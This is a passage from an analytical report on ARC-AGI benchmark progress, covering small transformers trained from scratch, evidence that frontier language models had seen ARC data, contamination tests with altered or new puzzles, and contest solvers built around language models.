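If the loop and the labels matter more than the architecture, an ordinary transformer with good labels might do as well as TRM. In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* (December 2025), Mithil Vakde, writing as mvakde, reported training one from scratch for about $2 and scoring 27.5% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. An improved version reached 44% in March 2026, according to Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. Training took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics processor, and training and testing together cost 67 cents. The network has eight layers and no recursion. It also scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

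The transformer scores almost the same as TRM, which is good evidence that reaching this level on ARC-AGI-1 does not require recursion. Both scores come from public tasks, so neither shows how the systems would do on hidden tasks.

Vakde gives each task a single label, which all its augmented copies share. The aim was to make the network store only what the copies have in common, and to leave it less room to memorise individual transformations. Sharing labels also reduces their number from nearly a million to about a thousand.

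Vakde then removed or changed parts of the system:

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 44% |
| No task labels | 24% |
| Number the cells in one long sequence | 24% |
| Train a separate network on each task | 20% |

The network's 24% score without labels is surprising because its only input is the test grid. It presumably recognises some puzzles by their appearance, since the inputs of an ARC task often look alike, and applies the rule it learned for similar grids. TRM scored zero because it had learned to depend on labels and was given wrong ones, whereas this network was trained without labels.

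The numbering of the cells builds in some of the designer's knowledge. In the full system, each cell has a row, a column and a third coordinate for the grid it belongs to, as if the output lay directly above the input. A cell and its counterpart in the other grid therefore share a row and a column. Vakde calls this the most obvious representation and objects to building assumptions into a network, but this assumption was worth 20 points. It is a mild assumption, mostly about basic geometry, and contains no information about which rules ARC puzzles use.

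Training a separate network on each task shows how much the system gains from other puzzles. ARC Prize had guessed that HRM would score about 21% if trained this way, based on CompressARC, a system by Isaac Liao and colleagues that trains on one puzzle at a time.

| Worked examples used in training | HRM | Vakde's transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation tasks and other public tasks | 41% | 44% |
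| Evaluation tasks only | 31% | Not reported |
| One evaluation task at a time | Not tested | 20% |

HRM lost only ten points without the extra tasks, so ARC Prize described the benefit of learning from other tasks as limited. But even without them, HRM could still learn from 399 other evaluation tasks. Vakde's result suggests that more than half of the score depends on having other ARC puzzles to learn from, although the settings that suited joint training may not have suited separate networks.

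### Scores since then

Networks of this type have improved slowly. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (November 2026) reports 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1, 5.4 points above TRM, and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2, 0.5 points above TRM. It also cites scores of 53.8% and 16.0% for URM, a larger related network with twice as many layers of processing and twice as much training.

Faisal reports in one sentence that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored much higher, at 35.69%, on the 2026 public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That would beat NVARC's winning score of 24.03% in the 2025 contest. But Faisal doesn't identify the developers or the training data. A network trained from scratch can still learn from hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles, so the score can't be compared with those of HRM and TRM.

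### The case for small data

Vakde defends this work mainly by arguing that it measures sample efficiency, or how much a system can learn from few examples. When developers can add unlimited artificial puzzles, a higher score may reflect only more data. If the training set stays at about a thousand public tasks, a higher score has to come from learning more from each one. Vakde argues that these tasks are enough because they cover every concept needed for the evaluation set, and wants ARC Prize to ban artificial puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

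Chollet's definition of intelligence discounts skill by priors and experience, so a 44% score after training on a thousand tasks could be more impressive than a higher score after training on several hundred thousand. The designers' main contributions to these networks are the labels, the coordinates, the augmentations and the choice of training tasks, and anyone can remove these one at a time to measure their effects. The designers have not supplied a library of rules or a generator that embodies their ideas about ARC. Vakde calls augmentation ugly and wants to eliminate it too.

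Critics accused Vakde of "training on test". Vakde replied that the phrase properly means training on the answers, which stayed hidden, and that ARC expects solvers to learn from the worked examples. Under ARC Prize's policy, the test taker must not know what the test will be, and Vakde interprets "test taker" as the human developer. Vakde's position fits Chollet's developer-aware standard and ARC Prize's acceptance of test-time training.

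Vakde partly concedes another objection, that the system trains on all the test puzzles at once. A person taking the test can't study the examples of puzzle 400 before answering puzzle 1. The 20% from separate networks is a stricter measure in this respect, but those networks also don't train on the public training tasks, which a contestant may use. A fairer test would train on the public tasks first and then on one hidden puzzle at a time.

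Training from scratch also makes it easier to check whether a model was trained on the test answers. The answers to the public evaluation tasks are on the web, so Vakde considers language models' scores on those tasks useless. HRM and Vakde's transformer are trained only on data their developers chose, and their code is public, so anyone can check whether that data includes the answers.

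## Frontier models that had seen ARC data

The companies behind the leading language models publish little about their training data. Most of the evidence that these models have seen ARC comes from brief company statements and from the reasoning the models write out as they solve puzzles.

### OpenAI's o3 preview

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model (a language model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers). ARC Prize had tested a preview version on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, where it scored 76% with a limit on computing power and 88% without one, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The best private score in the 2024 contest was 55.5%.

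ARC Prize's chart of the results labelled the model "tuned". Chollet explained that OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 tasks, and had shared no other details. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so he could not say how much of the score was due to the training.

Some readers took "tuned" to mean that OpenAI had built a special version of o3 for the test. At the announcement, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had seemed to deny any ARC-specific work, but he broke off mid-sentence and also said "we target". An OpenAI employee then said more clearly that the company had used the same "fully general" model for all its o3 evaluations, that the ARC tasks were "a tiny fraction" of the training data, and that OpenAI had done no further fine-tuning for ARC on the finished model. Chollet still described the model as adapted to ARC, but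 added that the public training set exists for this purpose. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had not generated artificial ARC puzzles.

These statements are compatible. OpenAI denied making a separate ARC version and confirmed that its general version had trained on ARC tasks, but did not explain how. If the 300 tasks were only part of the text that o3 learned to predict, they probably had little influence. But OpenAI may have used them for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Some observers suspected this because holding back a quarter of the tasks looks like a way to measure progress on the rest. The "tiny fraction" is consistent with either possibility and is weak evidence of the effect on the score, since ARC's designers wrote the public training tasks to cover all the core knowledge that the hidden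 tasks require.

OpenAI broke no rule by training on ARC tasks, and the contest teams had done so too. The training mainly complicates comparisons between o3 and language models that had not trained on them. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, had a more basic objection, quoted in Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*: "The solver should not need much specific 'training'". She proposed testing such systems on variants of ARC tasks and on the same concepts outside ARC.

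### The o3 that OpenAI released

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored much lower, with 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. ARC Prize reports that OpenAI had not trained this version directly on ARC, though it had probably had some indirect exposure because the public tasks are on the web. (The same report describes the preview's training data as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which could mean more than 300 tasks, but the earlier statement is more specific.)

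The preview's lower score was 23 points above the released model's 53%. This gap can't be attributed to training on ARC alone, because OpenAI had also changed several other things. The released o3 was a different model that could also process images, and OpenAI had fine-tuned it for chat and other products. It also had less computing power for each answer than the preview.

Both versions of o3 scored 12 points higher when they moved up one computing power setting. At medium effort, the released o3 returned no answer for seven of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted these as wrong. At high effort it answered only 37 tasks and got 82% of them right, but ARC Prize warned against using this figure because the tasks it answered first tended to be easier.

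A clean comparison would need two versions of the same model, one trained with ARC tasks and one without, tested with the same amount of computing power. Neither OpenAI's statements nor ARC Prize's tests include such a comparison.

### Scores since then

By February 2026, several commercial models had passed the o3 preview's best score at a fraction of its cost. Vahdati and colleagues give these figures from ARC Prize's leaderboard:

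| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per ARC-AGI-1 task | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (Google) | 96% | $7.17 | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 93.0% | $1.88 | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 90.5% | $11.64 | 54.2% |

The o3 preview had cost $4,500 per task. Vahdati and colleagues attribute much of the saving since then to running fewer attempts in parallel.

The released o3 had scored 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at medium effort, so the best commercial score rose by more than 80 points in ten months. Faisal reports an even higher score, 91.25%, for the 2026 contest winner.

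Vahdati and colleagues say they cannot tell whether larger models score higher because they reason better or because of contamination and work aimed at the benchmark. At least one model in the table, Claude Opus 4.6, had trained on ARC-AGI-1 training data, according to Anthropic documentation cited in *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026). Beger and colleagues think other leading models probably had similar exposure.

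### Gemini's colour names

The evidence that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had seen ARC data comes from its own reasoning. When ARC Prize tested the model, it wrote, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." These pairs match the fixed code ARC uses to convert a puzzle's digits to the colours people see, but ARC Prize's prompt mentions neither ARC nor the colours.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. Even a guesser who knew ARC's ten colours but not their order would have only a 1 in 90 chance of matching both digits to the right colours. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training data contained enough ARC material for it to recognise the format from grids of digits alone.

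The excerpt shows that Gemini had been exposed to ARC material, but not which material. The colour code appears wherever people have published software for displaying the puzzles, so a model could learn it without training on any of the tasks. The excerpt also doesn't suggest that Gemini had seen the hidden tasks.

It is also unclear how much the exposure helped. Knowing that 6 is magenta doesn't reveal a puzzle's rule, but recognising ARC could help more, because a model that has read about many ARC puzzles has some idea which rules to try first. Chollet and colleagues believe exposure helps models solve ARC, but they say they cannot quantify the effect or tell whether the companies intended it.

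### Knowledge overfitting

The Foundation calls this problem knowledge overfitting. Hidden tasks protect a benchmark against a model that has only memorised its training examples.

The Foundation argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that keeping test puzzles hidden now offers less protection because reasoning models can solve puzzles that differ somewhat from those they trained on. A model that has trained on many puzzles of the same kind as the hidden ones needs only a modest ability to adapt to solve them.

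The Foundation describes a simple way to get enough puzzles for this. A developer asks a model to invent ARC-style tasks and solve them, writing out its reasoning. A program checks the answers, which is easy for ARC because an output grid is either right or wrong. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning and repeats the process with the improved model. The loop can produce millions of puzzles with very little human work. Contest teams also train on artificial puzzles, but this method teaches a model how to reason about them as well as what the answers look like.

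The Foundation believes that knowledge overfitting has affected both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence, the Gemini excerpt, is much weaker than the claim. A model might well know the colour code from practising on millions of ARC-like puzzles, or just from reading a few web pages about ARC. The Foundation does not show that any company has used the loop.

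The charge is also less serious than it may sound. A model that could only memorise would fail the hidden tasks however many similar puzzles it had seen, so a model that solves them must have some ability to adapt.

Poetiq, a company that builds software around language models, noted that many models do significantly worse on semi-private tasks than on public ones, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The Decoder suspects that the models had trained on the public tasks. But comparing public and hidden scores can't reveal knowledge overfitting, because it raises both. To detect it, researchers have to change the puzzles in ways that practice on ARC would not have prepared a model for.

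### Replacing the digits

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) changed the notation of the public evaluation tasks but kept the rules of the puzzles the same. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for every 0 and a question mark for every 1. They gave the original and altered versions to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort, with the same prompt, and ran each test twice.

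| Public evaluation set | Digits (two runs) | Symbols (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

On average, the score fell by about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 points on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-1 drop is much larger than the difference between runs. The ARC-AGI-2 drop is less certain because it amounts to only about nine tasks.

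Beger and colleagues infer that training on ARC has overfitted models such as GPT-5.2 to the digits. They call the experiment preliminary, and there are at least two other possible explanations. One is that language models have been trained on far more tables of digits than of punctuation marks, so they might handle the symbols less well even if they had never encountered ARC.

Digits also have an order, which symbols lack. In the main part of the study, Beger and colleagues asked three earlier models to state the rule they had found for each puzzle in ConceptARC. One puzzle asks for the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead listed the least frequent digits in ascending order and chose the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer, though a person looking at colours would be very unlikely to think of it. A model given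 only symbols could not use such a rule. Since a model can use the order of digits without having seen ARC, replacing them with symbols would lower its score for reasons unrelated to exposure.

When o3 received the grids as digits and could run Python code, 21% of its correct answers came with a rule that fit the examples but missed the intended idea. Among people's correct answers whose rules could be classified, 4% came with such a rule.

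A better test of exposure would shuffle the digits among themselves, so that 3 became 7 and 7 became 4, for example. The model would still see familiar characters that have an order, but ARC's colour code would no longer apply. Researchers could also make the same change to a new kind of grid puzzle. If scores fell as much there, ARC exposure would not be the explanation. The GPT-5.2 experiment included neither check.

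Beger and colleagues found that o3 with Python scored 75.6% on ConceptARC when it received the puzzles as digits but only 29.2% when it received them as pictures. People, who also worked from pictures, scored 73%. In 28% of its wrong answers to the picture version, o3 had stated the intended rule. It had often understood the puzzle but failed to produce the grid, partly because the models tested had trouble working out the grid's size from an image. A lower score in a new format can therefore underestimate what a model has understood, and doesn't by itself show that the model learned little beyond the original format.

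### Newly written puzzles

Another approach is to write new puzzles. For *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues created P-ARC, a set of 50 tasks in the ARC format. They tested five models on these tasks and on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, generally at low reasoning effort. Each model had one attempt per task in each of two runs.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 public training tasks | P-ARC | Drop in points |
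|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 64.0% | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 45.0% | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 31.0% | 53.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 24.0% | 48.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 17.0% | 46.4 |

Knowledge overfitting could have contributed to these very large drops, but the new tasks were also harder. Beger and colleagues estimate that P-ARC falls between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty, while the public training tasks are probably easier than ARC-AGI-1's hidden ones.

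Difficulty alone could explain much of the result. GPT-5.2 averaged 79% on the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 23% on those in ARC-AGI-2, so its successor's 31% at low effort is not surprising on a set of intermediate difficulty. Claude's 64% is close to its 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, where it had two attempts. These comparisons are rough because the models and settings differ, and exposure may have raised the older scores too.

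A study with human participants would help, because if people did almost as well on P-ARC as on ARC-AGI-1, difficulty could not explain drops of 40 or 50 points. Beger and colleagues checked only that the new puzzles were solvable. They showed each puzzle to team members other than its author and kept it if at least one of them solved it.

Exposure alone doesn't explain the differences between models either. Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly trained on ARC-AGI-1 data, yet its score fell the least. One reason may be that it used roughly twice as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) on the new puzzles as Gemini or GPT-5.4 did. The three had used similar amounts on the old puzzles.

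*PotARCin* also tests whether models can use a puzzle's rule in unfamiliar ways. A model has to write a program for the rule, judge whether five pairs of grids follow it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. A model that had only learned to produce ARC outputs should do badly on most of these tasks.

On the old tasks, GPT-5.4 scored between 74% and 85% on each of the five tests, compared with 84% on the usual test. This is evidence against very narrow training, although a model can sometimes pass by giving the simplest valid example. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on only 47% of the old tasks. A model that sometimes fails each test will pass all five less often than it passes each one, and if GPT-5.4's failures had been independent, the figure would have been 34%.

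On P-ARC, it passed all five on 6% of tasks. On the old tasks, when a model wrote a correct program but then got a related question wrong, its answer disagreed with its program 79% of the time. A model can evidently state a rule correctly without applying it reliably, even on puzzles it may have trained on.

### The case that the gains are general

The Decoder writes that AI companies are tuning their systems to "ARC's specific logic", but doesn't document this for any particular model. OpenAI said o3 was a general model whose training happened to include some ARC tasks, and the broader record gives that claim some support.

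Exposure alone is not enough to solve ARC. The Foundation reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that the latest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 when they answered without extended reasoning. These models had presumably read much of the same web text about ARC as the reasoning models. If they had memorised solutions to most ARC-like puzzles, they should have been able to reproduce many immediately. But the result does not rule out the loop the Foundation describes, whose benefits might appear only when a model writes out its reasoning.

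Reasoning models also improved outside ARC. Chollet and colleagues cite gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score at a leading university programming contest that year. Practice on coloured grids can't explain those results. The same kind of training may have produced all of these gains, since mathematics, programming and ARC all have plenty of material to learn from and answers that a computer can check. Chollet and colleagues argue that reasoning models are reliable only in fields with both features. If they are right, the progress is real and extends far beyond ARC, but it still depends on what the models have practised.

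ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software, and needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. This is some evidence that ARC-AGI-2 scores don't depend mainly on familiarity with grid puzzles, since a model relying on that familiarity would be expected to struggle when the format changed.

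## Contest programs built around language models

A language model can also be one part of a larger solver. It can read the worked examples and write whole Python programs, so developers no longer need a library of hand-written grid operations like those Wind's program combined. They decide how to describe the grids to the model, how many programs to request, how to check them and when to ask for corrections.

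### Sampling, checking and revising

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made this approach well known in June 2024 with the blog post *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle. Greenblatt kept the programs that reproduced the worked examples, according to the summary in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026).

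Suppose GPT-4o writes a correct program for a puzzle once in 1,000 tries. Ten tries would succeed about 1% of the time, but 8,000 tries would almost certainly produce a correct program. If the rate were one in 10,000, 8,000 tries would still succeed about 55% of the time. By comparison, Wind's search went through up to ten million results per puzzle, so the language model had narrowed the search a great deal.

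Greenblatt also supplied knowledge of ARC by writing descriptions of the grids by hand and giving GPT-4o worked solutions to other puzzles. His solver scored 43% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, while systems that answered directly with fixed weights scored at most 11%. Most of the score therefore came from what Greenblatt built around the model, but repeated sampling, which needs no knowledge of ARC, may have contributed more than the prompts.

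Later in 2024, another developer, Jeremy Berman, reported 53.6% with an evolutionary version. It ran each candidate Python program on the worked examples, kept the ones that came closest and asked the model to improve them. In 2025 Berman replaced the programs with instructions in English, which the model had to carry out on each grid because a computer can't execute them directly. This version, built on xAI's Grok-4, scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026). Berman had also changed the model, so the higher score doesn't show how much the switch to English helped.

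### Poetiq's refinement loop

ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop", referring to systems that produce an answer, check it and revise it. Poetiq's solver has a commercial model write code for each puzzle, runs the code, checks the result and fixes errors. It then combines several independent runs, as The Decoder describes.

ARC Prize tested this solver with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and verified a score of 54% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 3 Pro alone had scored 31%. Both results use the same model, so the 23-point gain comes from the loop and the extra computing it uses. The cost rose from $0.81 to about $31 per task, and the comparison doesn't show how Gemini would have scored with the same budget and no loop.

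Poetiq said it had developed the system without showing it any ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The company later reported 75% on the public evaluation tasks using GPT-5.2. That figure isn't comparable with the 54%, because both the model and the test set had changed.

One observer objected that Poetiq's solver was specific to ARC and might not transfer to practical uses. Poetiq agreed that the solver is specialised but said that the "meta system" behind it is general. The ARC score comes from the specialised solver, so evidence that the meta system is general has to come from other tasks.

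### The 2026 grid contest

Unlike Greenblatt, Berman and Poetiq, entrants in the Kaggle contest could not send puzzles to a commercial model, because their programs run offline. In 2026, each program had 12 hours to attempt 240 hidden tasks on four NVIDIA L4 graphics processors with 24 gigabytes of memory each. Nguyen and Trinh estimate that these tasks contain about 340 test inputs, which leaves roughly two minutes of the whole machine's time for each input.

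ARC Prize set a target of 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The Foundation announced the results on December 4, 2026. Faisal reports that four teams passed the target and shared a $150,000 bonus. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, compared with NVARC's 24.03% in 2025. Tufa Labs came second.

Chen's score equals 109.5 of the 120 private tasks. Half a task is possible because some tasks have more than one test input, and a program gets partial credit for solving only some of them. At this success rate the standard error is about 2.6 points, so chance could have affected the winner's margin over the target but can't account for the 67-point rise since 2025.

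Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) explains how Fields Model works. Faisal attributes the year's overall progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which could describe almost any leading entry since 2024. It is impossible to tell from the score alone how much Chen contributed and how much came from an underlying model. Under the contest rules, Fields Model could not have called a larger commercial model during the test, so that can't explain its score.

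### Frieder's coding agents

The system in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets* scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which covers the semi-private tasks. It uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model, as a coding agent that writes files, runs programs, reads the results and decides on the next step. Codex, software that OpenAI made for general programming work, carries out the agent's actions.

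Several agents work on each puzzle independently, each in its own workspace. For instance, on the miniature fill-the-grid puzzle, an agent whose first program spread the top-left cell across the grid would see that program fail on the second example and could rewrite it. A refiner stage then inspects the agents' solutions and revises the candidate outputs.

This approach is much like Greenblatt's method but makes fewer, better-informed attempts. In Greenblatt's method, GPT-4o mostly wrote each program without seeing the errors in earlier ones, whereas an agent can test an idea and build on the result. Frieder's agents can also choose their own tests, while Berman and Poetiq used a fixed loop for this.

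Much of the engineering went into fitting the model onto the contest machine. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 176 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits each, they would take up 352 gigabytes, but the machine's four processors have 96 gigabytes in total. Most of the parameters belong to "experts", small subnetworks that the model uses only a few of for each token. Frieder removed some experts and stored the rest at three bits per parameter. Further training, called distillation, taught the compressed model to imitate the original.

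Frieder also changed the serving software to keep part of each agent's history in main memory, so that it did not have to reprocess the session after every tool call. A small model trained on records of the agents' work sped up generation by predicting upcoming tokens for the large model to check.

Frieder used the same kind of records for reinforcement learning. The server stored the exact tokens the model had produced and the probability it had given them, and Frieder trained the model on these attempts. One of the two tracks' selected ARC-AGI-2 submissions loaded weights trained this way.

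If the model gained ARC-specific knowledge, it most likely did so during reinforcement learning. The records came from the software Frieder used in the contest, so they presumably show agents working on ARC puzzles or games. A model trained on them could learn which rules to expect, or just how to test programs efficiently, which would also be useful outside ARC.

Frieder concludes that there is "no silver bullet" and that the result comes from many design, inference and training choices together. This is a reason not to credit the score mainly to reinforcement learning or any other single component, but it doesn't show which choices suit ARC specifically and which would help an agent with any programming task.

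### Another team with the same model

Nguyen and Trinh built a solver around the same language model and ran it on the same hardware. Their best score on the semi-private tasks was 56.67%, 30 points below Frieder's. They started from a different compressed copy of the model and did not train it further.

Their first run with the model's full reasoning effort scored only 25.00%. The uncompressed set of experts left the processors enough memory to work on only a few puzzles at once, and a software fault restarted any attempt that took more than two hours. They estimated that a run at that speed would leave 160 of about 343 test inputs unanswered.

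Removing a quarter of the experts raised the score to 32.64%. Removing more experts and fixing the fault raised it to 44.17%. These changes let the model attempt more of the puzzles but gave it no information about ARC's rules.

The next large improvement, to 53.33%, combined several changes. One was a prompt that gave each grid's size and put every row on its own line, which added about five points in separate tests on public tasks. Like Greenblatt's descriptions, this prompt makes the grids easier for a language model to read, and it contains no information about a puzzle's rule.

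Nguyen and Trinh then let the model check its programs with a tool that reported which cells were wrong on the worked examples. In its first attempt at each puzzle, the model could submit a program to the tool at most twice. Two runs with this tool scored 54.44% and 55.28%, and a version with a smaller reasoning budget scored 56.67%. These differences are too small to rank the versions. Repeated runs of NVARC's program vary with a standard deviation of 1.94 points, and if the new solver varies as much, a difference between two single runs is meaningful only if it is at least about 5.4 points.

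The 30-point gap to Frieder's system is far larger than that, and memory limits alone don't explain it either. When Nguyen and Trinh tested the model on a larger processor with no time limit, it scored 49.31% on the public evaluation tasks with two attempts of up to 64,000 reasoning tokens each. Longer attempts did better on hard puzzles, so this isn't the highest score the model can reach. But Frieder's agents solved far more within the contest's time limit, which suggests their way of working, their training or both made an important difference.

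### How little the ARC training data added

Nguyen and Trinh also worked with Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model from the same family, and recorded what happened at each step.

| Change | Semi-private score |
|---|---|
| Original model, two long attempts | 26.81% |
| Model fine-tuned on ARC puzzles, shorter attempts | 28.19% |
| Limit the reasoning inside the serving software and speed up writing | 33.61% |
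| Ask for a program as well as an answer grid | 37.22% |
| Compress the weights, add repair attempts, lengthen the first attempt | 37.08% |
| Start a first attempt at every puzzle before any second attempt, and adjust limits to the deadline | 44.03% |

The model was fine-tuned on 1,036 of its own successful chains of reasoning on public ARC puzzles. With equal reasoning limits, the fine-tuned model solved 63 of 172 public test inputs and the original solved 57, a small gain that chance could easily produce.

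Better use of time accounts for most of the rise. When an attempt reached its limit, the model had to answer before it had finished reasoning. In one test of the original model, these answers were correct 8% of the time, compared with 42% to 86% for finished attempts, depending on their length. Some of this difference is because hard puzzles take longer, but the final schedule raised the score by seven points without changing the model.

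Asking for a program is more specific to ARC, but only because ARC puzzles come with examples that can be used to check it. The model never wrote Python unprompted in 344 attempts. When asked to turn its answer into a program, it produced 98 programs that fitted all the worked examples, and 76 of those also passed the test.

More training on ARC puzzles could lower a reasoning model's score. Nguyen and Trinh trained one version on 37,201 answer grids without any reasoning, and it scored 2.08%. They trained another on a larger set that included reasoning from other models, and it scored 29.03% with the same software that had given 44.03%. The cause is unclear.

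They also built 95,993 artificial puzzles from 12,000 rules. A computer selected the rules from a domain-specific language (DSL) and rejected any that behaved like a rule it already had. For each puzzle, it checked that the examples ruled out a list of similar rules and that 12 simple shortcuts all failed. These precautions address a weakness of earlier collections, in which two generators that looked different might teach the same rule.

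Training on artificial puzzles did not improve NVARC's 2025 program. The program averaged 28.96% on the semi-private tasks, and further training on real ARC tasks raised the average to 31.72%. A version trained on both the real tasks and the full artificial collection scored 28.61%. In a related experiment with 36,000 puzzles from a different generator, the model's accuracy on new puzzles from that generator rose from 6% to 62%, but its semi-private score ended at 26.53%.

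The solver clearly got better at its practice material without getting better at ARC. This doesn't show that artificial puzzles are useless, since about 90% of NVARC's original training data was artificial. In Nguyen and Trinh's collection, unlike in ARC, every input has exactly six colours and a strip that explains their roles, and no output is larger than its input. Artificial puzzles seem to help only when their designers capture what real ARC puzzles are like, which makes the designers' knowledge of ARC more important.

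### What people and models contributed

The work that people did for these systems moved from describing puzzles towards managing a model that could work more independently.

| System | What people supplied | What the language model supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2024 | Grid descriptions, worked prompts, sampling and checking | About 8,000 Python programs per puzzle |
| Berman, 2024 and 2025 | The procedure for choosing candidates and requesting revisions | Programs, later English instructions, and their revisions |
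| Poetiq, 2025 | The loop that runs code, checks it and combines runs | Programs and corrections |
| Nguyen and Trinh, 2026 | Compression, scheduling, the grid format and a checking tool | Reasoning, answer grids and programs |
| Frieder, 2026 | Separate workspaces, the refiner's role, compression and extra training | Ideas about the rule, programs, tests and revisions |

None of these systems needs a command for falling objects or for repairing symmetrical patterns, so the model has to infer such rules from the examples. These systems are much less specialised than Wind's program.

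However, the right-hand column also contains human knowledge. A language model learns Python, geometry and ways of solving puzzles from what people have written, and it may have trained on ARC material too. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the test inputs in ARC-AGI-2's public training set before Nguyen and Trinh trained it on any of them. It may have done so through general ability, since many of these tasks are easy, or it may have seen them before.

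### Stronger models or more engineering?

Nguyen and Trinh's experiments allow a rough comparison, because most of the relevant scores come from the same 120 semi-private tasks.

| System | Language model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, average of four runs | Qwen3 4B | 28.96% |
| NVARC as improved by Nguyen and Trinh, average of five runs | Qwen3 4B | 33.06% |
| Language model alone, no contest time limit | Qwen3.8-27B | 42.36% |
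| Nguyen and Trinh's best run with this model | Qwen3.8-27B | 44.03% |
| Nguyen and Trinh's best run | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 56.67% |
| Frieder | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 87.22% |

Another year of work on NVARC's program added about four points. Case and Danger instead combined the program with their symbolic solver and reached 31.53%. On this evidence, the best entries would have scored in the low thirties with the methods of 2025, although a different team might have improved those methods more.

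A newer language model did better with almost no engineering. The Foundation tested Qwen3.8-27B with its standard prompt, and it scored 42.36% at $0.45 per task. The comparison favours Qwen3.8-27B, which had no 12-hour limit and is much larger than the model NVARC used, so the difference isn't purely due to a year's progress in training. Its score fell to 22.8% at low reasoning effort and to 1.5% with reasoning switched off.

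Engineering matters at least as much in the last two rows, where two teams used the same model but scored 30 points apart. This engineering may not be specific to ARC. Nguyen and Trinh list their grid grammar, rule language and symmetry operations as specific to grids, but they think their scheduling, compression and reasoning limits could help a model with other work, though they haven't tested this. Frieder's agents, tools and compression are similarly general, and the main uncertainty is whether the reinforcement learning is too.

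The two causes also depend on each other, because an agent that tests programs is useful only if its model can write good ones. Nguyen and Trinh trained an older model, Qwen3 8B, to write programs for ARC. None of its 120 programs for 15 public evaluation tasks passed the worked examples. An early coding agent built on Qwen3.8-27B solved 5 of 20 test inputs, while the model alone solved 7 and 4 in two runs. The agent had a short reasoning budget, so this was not a fair test of what agents can do with the model. But the result fits the view that agents became effective on ARC-AGI-2 only once models were strong enough to use them.

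The rise since 2025 therefore reflects both stronger models and more engineering, and the known engineering contains less hand-written knowledge of ARC than the winning entries of 2020 to 2025 did. It is not yet known whether this is also true of the 91.25% result. Faisal reports that all the winning programs are open source, so other researchers could run Chen's program with a 2025 language model, or test it on problems unrelated to coloured grids, and see how much of its advantage remains.

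## Software wrapped around models in the ARC-AGI-3 games

A grid puzzle gives a solver everything it needs at once, but the ARC-AGI-3 games require a language model to act over many turns. The model depends on a harness, the software that shows it each new screen, passes on its moves and keeps what it has learned. Scores can depend heavily on the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a different one.

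### The games and the efficiency score

The board has 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player presses one of up to five unexplained keys, clicks a cell or undoes the last move. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine the ideas of earlier ones. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, so players need only core knowledge, which here includes simple physics.

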